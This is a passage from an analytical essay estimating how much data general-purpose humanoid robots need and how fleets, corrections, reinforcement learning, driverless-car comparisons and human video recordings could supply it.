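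More types of object helped at every number of demonstrations per object. With four types, halving the demonstrations for the rubbish task clearly lowered the score, but with 16 types it made almost no difference. Half the full dataset, about 50 demonstrations for each of 16 types, gave a score of about 85 out of 100.

A power law fitted their results fairly well:

shortfall from a perfect score = β × (number of object types)^α

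β is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α was −0.76 for rubbish and −0.72 for drinks, so doubling the number of object types removed about 40% of the remaining shortfall. But curves that level off fitted better, and Wu and colleagues tested only one to 16 types. They also told the robot which object to handle by drawing a box around it in the camera image. A robot that has to work this out from a spoken request would probably need more variety.

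The variety also has to be relevant. Differently shaped training objects helped a lot with rubbish, which comes in all shapes, and much less with drinks. So putting 1,000 humanoids in 1,000 workplaces should yield more useful data than putting them all in one warehouse. But robots are hard to move around. In the household study, the robots recorded in four settings, while people with handheld grippers recorded clothes folding in more than 200 homes with 5,000 different garments.

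### Shortcuts in fragmented data

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a dataset that is varied as a whole. Open X-Embodiment, a public robot dataset, contains over a million recorded attempts from separate projects, each with its own rooms and camera positions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three models trained on this dataset. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the dataset. The models had learned to choose a task from the look of the scene and ignore the instruction.

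Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly two features, such as the camera position and the object, are tied together in a dataset made of two equal parts that have nothing in common:

strength of the link = 4 ÷ (*C* + 4)

*C* is the total variety within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part contains one object filmed from one position, *C* is zero and the link is 1, so the camera position is enough to identify the object. If each part has four objects and four camera positions, all equally common, *C* is 8 and the link falls to a third.

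They then created the problem on a real robot arm by training π0 on one object filmed from one camera position and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the positions, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding a third object filmed from both positions raised success to 75%, even though none of the new recordings showed the swapped combinations. With the third object in the training data, camera position alone no longer identified the task.

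Extra variety can also make results worse. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success in new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero.

By default, a working fleet would produce fragmented data. A robot in a hotel would record towels in front of hotel walls, and one in a car plant would record metal parts beside welding machines. A model could learn to associate hotel walls with folding. Having some robots handle the same objects in several kinds of workplace would fix this, but customers have little reason to arrange it, so the developer would probably have to pay.

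Developers can also compare datasets by training a model on each. Generalist AI did this with eight datasets from three suppliers. Some recordings showed people doing set tasks, and others showed them doing whatever they liked. After further training on ten sets of long tasks, the models' prediction errors differed by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets. The company says that quality and variety matter more than volume, but outsiders can't check this from the comparison because it doesn't give the datasets' sizes.

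The ranking also changed with the measure. The dataset with the largest prediction errors on dexterity and practical applications did best on applications and generalisation under a second measure. That measure shows whether the movements a model generates stay close to ones that people made. Generalist AI thinks such a dataset may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from the results of its own attempts. The same hour of data could therefore be more useful to one developer than to another.

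### Failures with a human correction

Polished demonstrations contain too few mistakes to teach recovery, and adding more doesn't help. A policy that traps a sleeve under the shirt still has no example of how to free it. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* attributes the failures that remained after 120 hours to this lack of recovery examples.

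They turned to DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Several robots run the current policy while people watch. When a robot gets into trouble, a person takes control, fixes the problem or finishes that step, and hands control back. The program then retrains the policy on equal numbers of corrections and original demonstrations, so that it doesn't lose the skills it already had.

The team collects more corrections for the steps that fail most often. Suppose the robot is learning ten steps and succeeds 50% of the time at one and 95% of the time at each of the other nine. The team's formula gives the weak step 24% of the corrections and each of the others about 8%.

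Folding success rose from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93% over three rounds of corrections. This shows that corrections can bring large gains, at least when a model still fails often. It doesn't show that they would take the model that had reached 84% to 93%, because the experiment started with a different model.

Fang and colleagues compared corrections with extra demonstrations more directly. Their phone showed the user where the policy planned to move, so the user could record a correction before any robot made the mistake. Across four tasks, including pouring seasoning and bagging snacks, corrections required as little as half the data that extra demonstrations did.

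Corrections can also make a robot perform worse. In the towel-folding task, the robot's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50 with corrections that an expert recorded after watching videos of failures. It was 0.88 with corrections from users who could see the current policy's plans as they recorded. Corrections also generalised better when they came from several scenes. In a block-sorting test, 48 corrections from one scene raised the average score in three other scenes from 0.66 to 0.87. Taking 12 from each of the four scenes instead raised that average to 0.93, but the first scene scored 0.81, compared with 0.86 when it supplied all 48.

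### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Corrections still need a person to watch the robot. A large fleet would mostly work alone, and imitation can't do much with the robots' failures, because a policy trained to copy a robot dropping a cup learns to drop cups. Reinforcement learning can use both successes and failures. The robot attempts a task and saves a record of what it saw, what it did and whether it succeeded. A second program, called a critic, learns from these records to predict how well a movement will turn out. The critic's scores then steer the robot towards better movements, and the process repeats.

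The hard part is deciding which movements deserve the credit or blame, because success or failure usually becomes clear only at the end. The critic learns to make its scores satisfy this rule:

score of a movement = reward now + γ × value of the next situation

The value of a situation is the result the critic predicts from there, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. If a robot usually drops a cup after gripping it by the rim, the critic learns to assign a low value to that grip. It then gives a low score to the movement that leads to the grip, even though the cup doesn't fall until several seconds later.

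*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to learn from a robot's own attempts. The first retrained the policy only on its successful attempts, without a critic (a model that scores possible movements). The second left the policy unchanged but had it propose 32 movements at each step, and the robot carried out the one the critic scored highest. The third used the critic's scores to retrain the policy.

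They ran all three in simulation with π0.5, a successor to π0. The model had to pick up household objects, and it began with a success rate of about 30%. Each version went through ten rounds of 20 attempts per task, on as many as 144 tasks. When the robot trained on several tasks at once, retraining with the critic beat retraining on successes by 43 to 50 percentage points on those tasks. Choosing among 32 proposals beat retraining on successes by 15 to 21 points.

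The gains also carried over to conditions the robot had not practised. Methods with a critic improved on the original policy by up to 58 points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects. This required varied training tasks. Practising one task made the robot worse with new objects, and practising with one object in 16 scenes barely helped. Adding soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects to the training tasks raised success with wine bottles from 24% to 44%, but only when the critic chose among proposals. Retraining the policy worked better overall but left it worse at picking up wine bottles than it had been at the start.

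The experiment covers only picking things up, in a simulator that detects success and resets the scene automatically. A real robot needs a person or another machine to put the objects back. The starting policy also has to succeed sometimes, because practice builds on those successes. When Korniak and colleagues tried a simulated benchmark whose tasks had less in common, practicing on up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on new ones.

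Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, combined practice with human corrections in its 2025 model π*0.6. Korniak and colleagues outline the method, called RECAP. Its critic judges situations instead of individual movements, and the program calculates an advantage for what the robot did over the next few steps:

advantage = rewards during those steps + value afterwards − value before

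Suppose the value is the chance of success and no reward arrives until the end. A clumsy grip that lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.3 has an advantage of −0.3. If a person then takes over and repositions the hand, raising the chance to 0.7, that correction has an advantage of +0.4. The program labels movements as good if their advantage is above a set threshold and bad otherwise, then trains the policy on all of them with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always gets the "good" label, so it has learned from the clumsy grip without learning to repeat it.

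The table compares what an hour of each type of recording offers.

| Type of recording | Learning by imitation | Reinforcement learning | Human time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful teleoperation | Shows how to do the task | Shows what success looks like | The full hour |
| Unattended success | Makes existing skills more reliable | Shows which situations lead to success | Little, apart from resetting objects |
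| Unattended failure | Almost nothing | Shows which movements make things worse | Little, apart from resetting objects |
| Failure with a correction | Shows how to recover | Shows both the mistake and the recovery | Supervision, plus a few minutes of control |

Reinforcement learning therefore makes more of a fleet's unattended work useful for training, but extra practice also eventually brings little benefit. Korniak and colleagues found little improvement from going far beyond ten rounds of 20 attempts. If one attempt takes 30 seconds, 200 attempts take 100 minutes per task. A working fleet would pass 200 attempts at every common task almost immediately.

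### Tasks with slow results

The rounds also limit how much a larger fleet can speed up learning. Korniak and colleagues got better results by splitting the same amount of practice into several rounds than by collecting it all at once, because each round starts from an improved policy. A thousand robots can share the attempts in one round, but the next round can't start until the results are in and the policy has been retrained. That sets a minimum:

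shortest learning time = number of rounds × (time until the result is known + time to retrain)

The result of picking up a cup is clear within seconds, so retraining takes up most of each round. The result of pruning an apple tree may not be clear until the next harvest, so ten rounds would take about ten years with 100 robots or with 100 million. The larger fleet could try more ways of pruning on more kinds of tree, and so might need fewer rounds, but each round would still take about a year. Waterproofing a roof has the same problem, because a bad seal may not leak until winter.

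A critic, which is a model trained to predict outcomes, could shorten the wait by predicting the harvest from the buds, though it would first need data from some harvests. A robot can also copy an experienced gardener, whose habits already reflect decades of results. Slow feedback therefore matters most when robots must do better than people or do something people have never done. The results of most kitchen and warehouse jobs are visible within minutes.

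### A range for the useful share

Nobody has reported measuring the useful share for a fleet of humanoids. A developer could measure it by training one model on the fleet's recordings and several others on different amounts of the varied, well-made demonstrations assumed in the target. If 10,000 hours of fleet recordings improved a model as much as 1,000 hours of those demonstrations, the useful share would be 10%.

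Without such a test, the best available approach is to roughly estimate what share of the recording is good enough to use and what share of that is new, then multiply the two.

| Case | Good enough to use | New | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a few robots repeating one job | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Middle: a mixed fleet with some corrections | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| High: a centre that changes tasks as soon as progress slows | 70% | 70% | About 50% |

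The 40% and 70% are close to the two estimates from Wuhan. The 2% assumes that recordings of a job add nothing new after the first 120 hours, and that three robots each record it for five hours a day for a year. The other numbers are guesses. A centre's published total of usable hours already excludes bad recordings, so only the "new" column applies to it.

Corrections give another way to estimate the middle case. If a person takes over to correct the robot for three minutes in every hour, corrections make up 5% of the recording. Counting them double, based on the best result from Fang and colleagues, makes the useful share 10% even if the rest of the hour is worthless. That matches Paxton's allowance for idle and useless time.

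At Liuzhou, one attempt in 50 produced a usable movement. That rate would put even experienced trainers near the bottom of the range, before discounting for repetition. Training methods that learn from failed attempts would raise the usable share.

The useful share of a fleet's recordings will change as the fleet grows, because the number of useful hours depends on how many different things the robots do. If each task stops improving after 120 hours of data, 10,000 tasks would provide 1.2 million useful hours, slightly more than the lowest target. At the same rate, 100 tasks would provide only 12,000 useful hours, which seven robots could record in a year at five hours a day. If thousands of robots recorded those same 100 tasks, with no new places or objects, well below 1% of their hours would be useful.

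## The calculation for fleets of 10,000, one million and 100 million robots

Every input to the formula now has a rough range, so we can estimate how long a given fleet would take. The table uses Goldberg's target of 877 million useful hours and assumes that each robot records for ten hours a day. Ten hours is twice the middle estimate for a fleet in ordinary use and slightly below the estimate for robots that their maker runs day and night.

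| Fleet | Hours recorded a day | If all are useful | If 10% are useful | If 1% are useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 24 years | 240 years | 2,400 years |
| 1 million | 10 million | 88 days | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| 100 million | 1 billion | Under a day | 9 days | 88 days |

Even with 20,000 robots, Tesla's planned Academy would be near the top row. If half of its recordings were useful, it would need 24 years. But the same robots would collect a million useful hours in ten days, and 56 million, the target based on Llama 2's token count, in about 18 months.

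### Which input matters most

If one million robots each recorded ten hours a day and 10% of those hours were useful, they would take 2.4 years to collect 877 million useful hours. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Worst value | Time needed | Best value | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | 10,000 | 240 years | 100 million | 9 days |
| Target in useful hours | 877 million | 2.4 years | 1 million | 1 day |
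| Useful share | 1% | 24 years | 50% | 6 months |
| Recorded hours a day | 2 | 12 years | 12 | 2 years |

Fleet size has the widest range, but companies with enough money can choose how many robots to build, unlike the target. The target spans a factor of 877, which makes it by far the largest unknown. The useful share comes next, with a factor of 50. Recorded hours matter least because they can't exceed 24 per robot per day.

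Every input except recorded hours could conceivably be improved tenfold, and each improvement would increase the amount of useful data equally, but the costs differ. At Todd's eventual price of $10,000 per robot, expanding the fleet from one million to ten million would cost $90 billion. Raising the useful share from 1% to 10% by varying the robots' work would yield just as much useful data, though nobody has done this with a large fleet.

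The uncertainties also multiply. For a fleet of one million, the estimate ranges from four hours with the best values of the other three inputs to 120 years with the worst.

### A fleet that grows

No company will switch on a million robots in one day. If the fleet doubles every year and grows smoothly, the running total after *t* years has the same form as the earlier one for robots built:

useful hours = *F* × *h* × *s* × (2^*t* − 1) ÷ 0.693

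*F* is the starting fleet, *h* is the recorded hours per robot per year and *s* is the useful share. If 1% of recorded hours are useful, one million robots recording ten hours a day produce about 36.5 million useful hours a year. The target is 24 times that. Multiplying 24 by 0.693 and adding 1 gives 17.6, so 2^*t* must reach 17.6, which takes 4.1 years. By then the fleet is 17.6 times its starting size.

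| Useful share | Years to collect 877 million useful hours | Fleet by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.7 million |
| 1% | 4.1 | 18 million |
| 0.1% | 7.4 | 167 million |

A fixed fleet would need 24 years in the second case. A growing fleet would need much less time because it would collect more than half of the hours in the final year, when it is largest.

The fleet takes 6.6 years to grow from one million to 100 million robots. With a useful share of 1% or more, it gathers the target amount of data years before it reaches 100 million. The calculation leaves out anything recorded before the fleet reached one million. If the fleet had doubled every year until then, and owners had saved recordings at the same rate, those earlier recordings would have supplied 527 million useful hours in the 10% case. The fleet would then pass the target at about 1.7 million robots instead of 2.7 million.

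In the 1% case, however, customers would have to buy most of the 18 million robots before there was enough data to train a general-purpose model, so demand for robots that do narrow jobs would have to keep the fleet doubling for four years.

### What would make the data arrive later

While the fleet grows from one million to 100 million robots, it records about 520 billion hours. If 1% of those hours are useful, that is 5.2 billion, or six times Goldberg's target. For the fleet to reach 100 million before it had collected enough data, the amount needed would have to be more than six times that target. If 10% of the hours are useful, it would have to be about 60 times the target.

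An error of that size is possible. Extending the success curve in *Open-HumanWAM* to a 90% success rate in randomised conditions gave an estimate of more than 40 billion hours. If 10% of the hours the fleet recorded were useful, it would collect that many shortly before it reached 100 million robots, but if only 1% were useful, it would have to grow to around 760 million. The estimate relies on a curve for video of people and extends it far beyond the measurements, but it shows how a stricter standard could change the answer.

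A falling useful share is a more likely problem, because later robots will often repeat what earlier ones have done. At 120 useful hours per task, 877 million hours would require 7.3 million different tasks. If the useful share started at 1% and halved every time the fleet doubled, the fleet would collect 36.5 million useful hours a year regardless of its size. It would have only 28% of the target when it reached 100 million robots.

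Needing separate data for each robot design could also cause a long delay. Different language models can train on the same text, but two robots with different hands must move differently to pick up the same cup. A reader commenting on *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* asks whether each type of robot would need its own 2 trillion tokens.

If each design needed its own 877 million hours and only 1% of recordings were useful, a fleet split equally among six designs would not gather enough data for any of them until it reached 100 million robots. A design that made up a third of the fleet would have enough data sooner, when the total fleet was about 51 million. The delay with six designs would be the same if data transferred perfectly between designs but six companies of equal size refused to share it.

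Complete separation seems unlikely, since Black and colleagues and others already pretrain on several kinds of robot together. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer vision conference, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads AI at Tesla, showed a network that generates video of what a car's cameras would see after a given steering command. He said that with "some more data added", the same network could do this for an Optimus walking through a factory. But predicting what a camera will see as a robot walks is easier to transfer than controlling its fingers, and he gave no measurements of how much Optimus data the network needed.

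### Training on the recordings

A model can't learn from the recordings until a computer has processed them. Generalist AI reports that the system it built for GEN-0 can process 6.85 years (about 60,000 hours) of recordings per day of training. At that rate, it could process the company's 270,000 hours in four and a half days, but one pass through 100,000 years of recordings would take about 40 years.

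The next table compares that speed with the rate at which each fleet would record.

| Fleet | Recorded in one day | Systems needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 years | 2 |
| 1 million | 1,140 years | 167 |
| 100 million | 114,000 years | 16,700 |

About 6,000 robots would produce enough data to keep one system busy. To process 100,000 years of data in three months, a developer would need about 160 systems working together, though a single training run can't always use additional chips efficiently. The cost is hard to estimate because Generalist AI doesn't give the number of chips in its system.

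Computation could therefore become the bottleneck, especially if a general-purpose robot needs a larger model. A model ten times the size needs roughly ten times as much computation to process each hour of data. If only 1% of the recordings were useful, processing just those would reduce the number of systems needed for the 100-million-robot fleet from 16,700 to 167. It would not shorten the 40-year pass, because Goldberg's 100,000 years already consist of useful hours.

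### Storage and upload

The recordings also have to get from the robot to the computer. Generalist AI says it compressed "dozens of Petabytes" of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). If that means 24 petabytes for the 270,000 hours, each hour comes to about 90 gigabytes. The wording suggests that this was the size before compression, but the company doesn't say so clearly.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar number for raw video. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, takes up 921,600 bytes, so one camera recording 30 images a second produces about 100 gigabytes an hour. Compressed video takes up much less space. If three cameras each save high-definition video at 5 megabits a second, together they produce 6.75 gigabytes an hour. Three readings from each of 50 joints, saved 200 times a second at four bytes each, add 0.4 gigabytes, for a total of about 7 gigabytes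 an hour.

| Recorded in one day | At 90 GB an hour | At 7 GB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot | 900 GB | 70 GB |
| 10,000 robots | 9 petabytes | 0.7 petabytes |
| 1 million robots | 0.9 exabytes | 0.07 exabytes |
| 100 million robots | 90 exabytes | 7 exabytes |

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates in *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) that people used 7,300 exabytes of data over fixed connections and 1,500 over mobile ones in 2025, or about 24 exabytes a day in total. An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes. At 90 gigabytes an hour, 100 million robots would upload almost four times the world's internet traffic. At 7 gigabytes an hour, they would add about 29% to it. One million robots would add less than 4% at either rate.

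Traffic is growing. At the 16% a year that ITU reports for fixed connections since 2021, it would more than quadruple in ten years. But mobile networks would struggle to carry the robots' data. Ericsson puts worldwide mobile traffic at about 220 exabytes a month in the second quarter of 2026, or 7.3 a day, so even the compressed recordings of 100 million robots would nearly double it. Robots would also be uploading, while networks mostly carry downloads, although Digital Today reports that uploads grew faster than downloads at 43 of the 55 mobile operators Ericsson surveyed.

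A robot could upload through its building's wired connection, including at night. Sending 900 gigabytes over 24 hours requires a steady 83 megabits a second, more than many home connections can upload, while sending 70 gigabytes requires 6.5 megabits a second. Uploading becomes difficult even with a small fleet if a company wants to keep its recordings in high quality. Generalist AI had dedicated internet lines laid and built its own upload machines when it was collecting 10,000 hours a week, which is as much as 143 robots would record at ten hours a day.

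Storage is expensive mainly if the developer keeps every recording. At 90 gigabytes an hour, the target of 877 million useful hours would take up 79 exabytes. One copy would cost about $1.6 billion at an assumed disk price of $20 per terabyte, which is small compared with the cost of the robots. But if only 1% of recordings were useful and the developer stored them all before selecting those, the disks would cost around $160 billion.

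### What to keep

For these reasons, a large fleet would have to discard most of what its sensors pick up, as Tesla already does with its cars. Elluswamy described a supply of 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store, and Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla's cars generate this much every day. At that rate, they generate 100,000 years of driving in 200 days. A fleet of 100 million robots would generate more than 200 times as much per day as Tesla's cars.

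Elluswamy listed three ways to choose which data a car keeps. Engineers can write explicit triggers, train small networks to recognise particular situations, or compare the driving model's predictions with what happened. On a humanoid, a trigger might be a sudden force on a fingertip or a person taking control. The robot would hold the last minute of recordings in memory, so that if a cup fell, it could save the recording of the grip that caused the fall as well as the fall.

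Each method misses some useful data. Triggers miss anything the engineers didn't think of, and a small network finds only the kinds of situations it was trained on. Looking for failed predictions can catch events that nobody listed, but it misses mistakes that look normal at the time, such as a lid that seems tight and leaks the next day. It also discards routine successes. If a critic were trained only on surprising moments, its estimates of how often an ordinary grip works would be skewed, so the developer would need to keep some uneventful hours too.

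Random sampling is the simplest way to get those. A robot that saves one random hour in every 100 keeps common and rare events in their true proportions, but loses 99% of the rare ones. If a fleet of a million robots has a certain mishap once every 10,000 hours, it will happen 1,000 times a day, and the sample will include ten. Elluswamy warns that a random sample of Tesla's driving would be mostly uneventful motorway driving. Saving fewer images per second is another form of sampling. This hardly matters while a robot waits for a lift, but the recording can miss the moment a plate slips.

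Compression keeps the whole event at lower quality. Video software saves space by storing mainly the changes between images and by dropping detail that people rarely notice. A robot may need some of that detail, such as the edge of a clear plastic bag or the slight movement of a fingertip starting to slide. Force and joint readings take up too little space to be worth degrading.

Combining these methods would solve most of the upload problem. If the robots in a fleet of 100 million sent only 1% of their recorded hours, compressed to 7 gigabytes per hour, they would add 0.3% to the world's 2025 internet traffic. This works only if the robots' filters select the right 1%. If the filters miss half of the useful hours, the fleet takes twice as long to reach its target, and the deleted recordings can't be recovered.

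### A check against driverless cars

Tesla and Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, offer a way to test this kind of calculation. Both have put large fleets on the road, and they have recorded vastly different numbers of miles.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers the car while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. Customers had driven 18.0 billion miles with it by late November 2026, including 7.17 billion in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. Tesla separately counts the miles driven by robotaxis with no safety monitor in the car, and that total had just passed 6 million. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million every quarter.

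So Tesla has recorded about 66 times as many supervised miles as Waymo has driverless miles, but Waymo has driven at least 45 times as many driverless miles as Tesla. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, though Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that these may include supervised miles.

The two services also cover very different areas. Waymo carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas and completes over 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*). In October it enlarged its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla drives without supervision in parts of six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, mostly on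 slower roads. Its San Francisco service still has safety drivers (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*).

Comparing the two companies at their first million driverless miles is fairer. Waymo had by then driven "tens of millions" of miles on public roads, so fewer than 100 million (Waymo, 2023). At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is at most 3.3 million hours. Tesla reached the same point between July and September 2026, when its customers had driven more than 10 billion supervised miles, or over 330 million hours.

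Tesla therefore had at least 100 times as many driving hours as Waymo when each reached the same point. In the formula, this means that either an hour of Tesla's driving was worth at most 1% of an hour of Waymo's, or Waymo got much of what it needed from sources other than driving.

Both are probably true to some extent. Waymo had also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation by then. It maps each city with human drivers before it opens there, and its cars carry laser scanners as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Tesla's 18 billion figure counts miles driven, which cars report when the driver parks, and the company saves only a small selection of the video for training. The comparison can't separate the effects of the data from those of the sensors, maps and simulation, but it does show that a fleet with a hundred times as many recorded hours can still end up behind.

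Customers who own humanoids might run them for less than the two hours a day in the low estimate, judging by how Tesla owners use supervised self-driving. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that North American customers drove 9.48 billion supervised miles in twelve months, and Carscoops puts the number of equipped cars at over a million. Spread across a million cars, that is 26 miles a day each, which takes less than an hour.

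It is too early to say how Tesla's driverless cars compare with Waymo's on safety. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo did this analysis itself, but used crash reports that the government requires and publishes. Tesla reports no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about two injury crashes, with a one in eight chance of none. In an earlier count, Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes of all kinds in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, about four times the human rate.

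Tesla's large fleet may still prove useful. Its driverless total grew from 380,000 miles in July (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) to 6 million in late November, doubling about once a month. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*). If the same software works in city after city with little new data, the billions of supervised miles may be part of the reason.

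Those miles have not yet made customers' cars driverless. According to Electrek, Musk first suggested that 6 billion miles of data would be enough, then raised the figure to 10 billion. The fleet passed 10 billion in May 2026, and owners still have to watch the road. Tesla now says customers' cars may drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only in its robotaxi zones. At the current rate of about a billion miles every three weeks, the total will be around 25 billion by then. If Tesla meets that date, Musk's first estimate will have been too low by a factor of about four, even though it covered only driving, which Tesla had already spent years recording. Data targets for general-purpose robots rest on much less evidence.

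## Collecting the data without robots

People already do nearly all the physical jobs that a general-purpose robot would have to learn. If robots could learn from recordings of people at work, developers could gather the data before building a fleet, or without building one.

### GEN-1

The most striking results so far come from Generalist AI, the company behind GEN-0 and its scaling law. *GEN-1* (2026) describes a new model trained from scratch on more than 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of recordings from low-cost devices that people wore during everyday activities. None of the recordings came from robots. To teach the model a particular job, the company added about one hour of robot data, from which the model had to learn both the job and the robot's body. For the tasks on which GEN-0 reached 99%, the company had used over 550 hours of practice data.

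| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist AI's main result is the averages in the last row, which match the mean of just these three tasks. The company also shows robots folding 86 T-shirts in a row, packing blocks over 1,800 times and sorting car parts into kits for an hour, all without help. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. At 12 seconds a box, a 99% success rate means about three failures an hour, which a business could tolerate if a person nearby can fix them.

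The rise from 19% to 64% is the best evidence that human recordings help, because both figures are for the same design, without and with pretraining. The rise from 64% to 99% has several causes. Average failures fell from 36% to 1%, while the data slightly less than doubled from 270,000 hours. For more data alone to explain that, the failure rate would have to be proportional to the amount of data to the power −5.8, but the exponent was only −0.72 on the easiest of Xu and colleagues' peg tasks. Generalist AI also credits better algorithms, more computation, human guidance and reinforcement learning. It does not say whether the one hour of robot data includes the robot's own practice.

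The company acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs need even higher success rates or speeds. It also warns that the model's improvised movements can be unwelcome. The success rates are the company's own figures, and The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes them to the company without citing any outside test.

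### From a person's hand to a robot's

Web video has no action labels, so *EgoDex* (2025) used a headset that tracked the wearer's hands as it filmed. The dataset contains 829 hours of video covering 194 tabletop tasks. Tracking hands during recording is accurate, but only people who have the headset can contribute data.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, also used ordinary head-mounted cameras and worked out the movement afterwards. Their study, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours of egocentric video, including EgoDex. One program estimates how the camera moved through the room, and another finds 21 points on each hand. The wrist's movement then follows from two lines:

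wrist in the room = camera in the room × wrist as the camera sees it

movement by time *t* = (wrist at the start)⁻¹ × wrist at time *t*

Each term is a matrix that holds a position and an orientation. The first line corrects for the wearer's head turning, and the second measures the wrist's movement from where it began, so it doesn't matter where in the room the person stood. For the fingers, a third program searches for the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match the 21 points without bending any joint too far.

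The finger labels mattered a lot. When Zheng and colleagues trained on wrist movements alone, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

A handheld or worn gripper avoids the finger problem. The person uses the same kind of gripper as the robot, so the label is where the gripper went and how far it opened. But the person can only do tasks that a gripper can do.

In either case, the biggest gap in the data is force. A teleoperator's saved commands reflect how hard the robot pressed, but hand tracking records only where the hand was. *Ego2Contact* (2026) attempts to predict touch from first-person video, but predictions from images are weakest where the fingers hide the object.

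Some devices measure force directly. Ginger River Review's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work* translates an account by a Chinese writer who took a temporary job recording data. Electrodes on all five fingers and a band around the forearm measured pressure and muscle activity. One task was to squeeze a toothpaste tube 240 times in a day, each time with three fingers and the tube tilted at 45 degrees. The writer remarks that nobody squeezes toothpaste like this. The recordings included the missing force data but, because of the instructions, lost much of the natural variety that makes human recordings attractive.

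### How much the recordings help

Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video, then trained each one on up to 100 robot demonstrations per task. The five tasks were hard for fingers, such as separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1. The error in predicting human movements fell along an almost perfectly straight line on a logarithmic scale:

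L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the average squared error. Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, giving an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. The line would still reach zero at around 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before then. That figure is very uncertain because the constants are rounded, and Zheng and colleagues do not extend the line beyond their data.

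They also tested how little robot data a new task needs. After training the model on the human video, they trained it on 50 hours of people and four hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, recorded with matching cameras. The robot then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and scored 0.88. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Models trained on only the large video dataset or only the matched recordings failed. So a small amount of matched robot data seems to make the larger human dataset usable.

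Their main robot had a humanlike upper body, but its base and torso stayed still. *λ0* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, extends the method to humanoids that walk. Its developers recorded 500 hours of people carrying, cleaning and tidying in homes, shops, offices and factories. Each person wore a camera at the height of a Unitree G1's head, along with sensors that tracked the whole body. Software drew the robot's arms over the person's in the video and adjusted the recorded movements to suit the robot.

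That adjustment is difficult because a G1 is shorter than most adults and has different proportions. On 50 tasks, replaying the human movements unchanged left the robot's hands an average of 17 centimetres from where they should have been. Repeated corrections reduced the error to 3.8 centimetres. That is accurate enough to move a box, but the BMW job required parts to be within 5 millimetres.

With all its training, including robot demonstrations, λ0 succeeded in 25 of 40 attempts at four real tasks: throwing away a bottle, storing a toy, carrying a box and placing a chair. The next-best model, π0.5, succeeded in 16. With only 40 attempts each, chance could explain part of that difference. When λ0's developers left out all the human recordings but kept the same robot demonstrations, it succeeded in only six attempts, a drop that chance is less likely to explain. When they varied only the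 amount of whole-body data, average progress through the tasks rose steadily, from 59.9% with none to 80.4% with all 500 hours.

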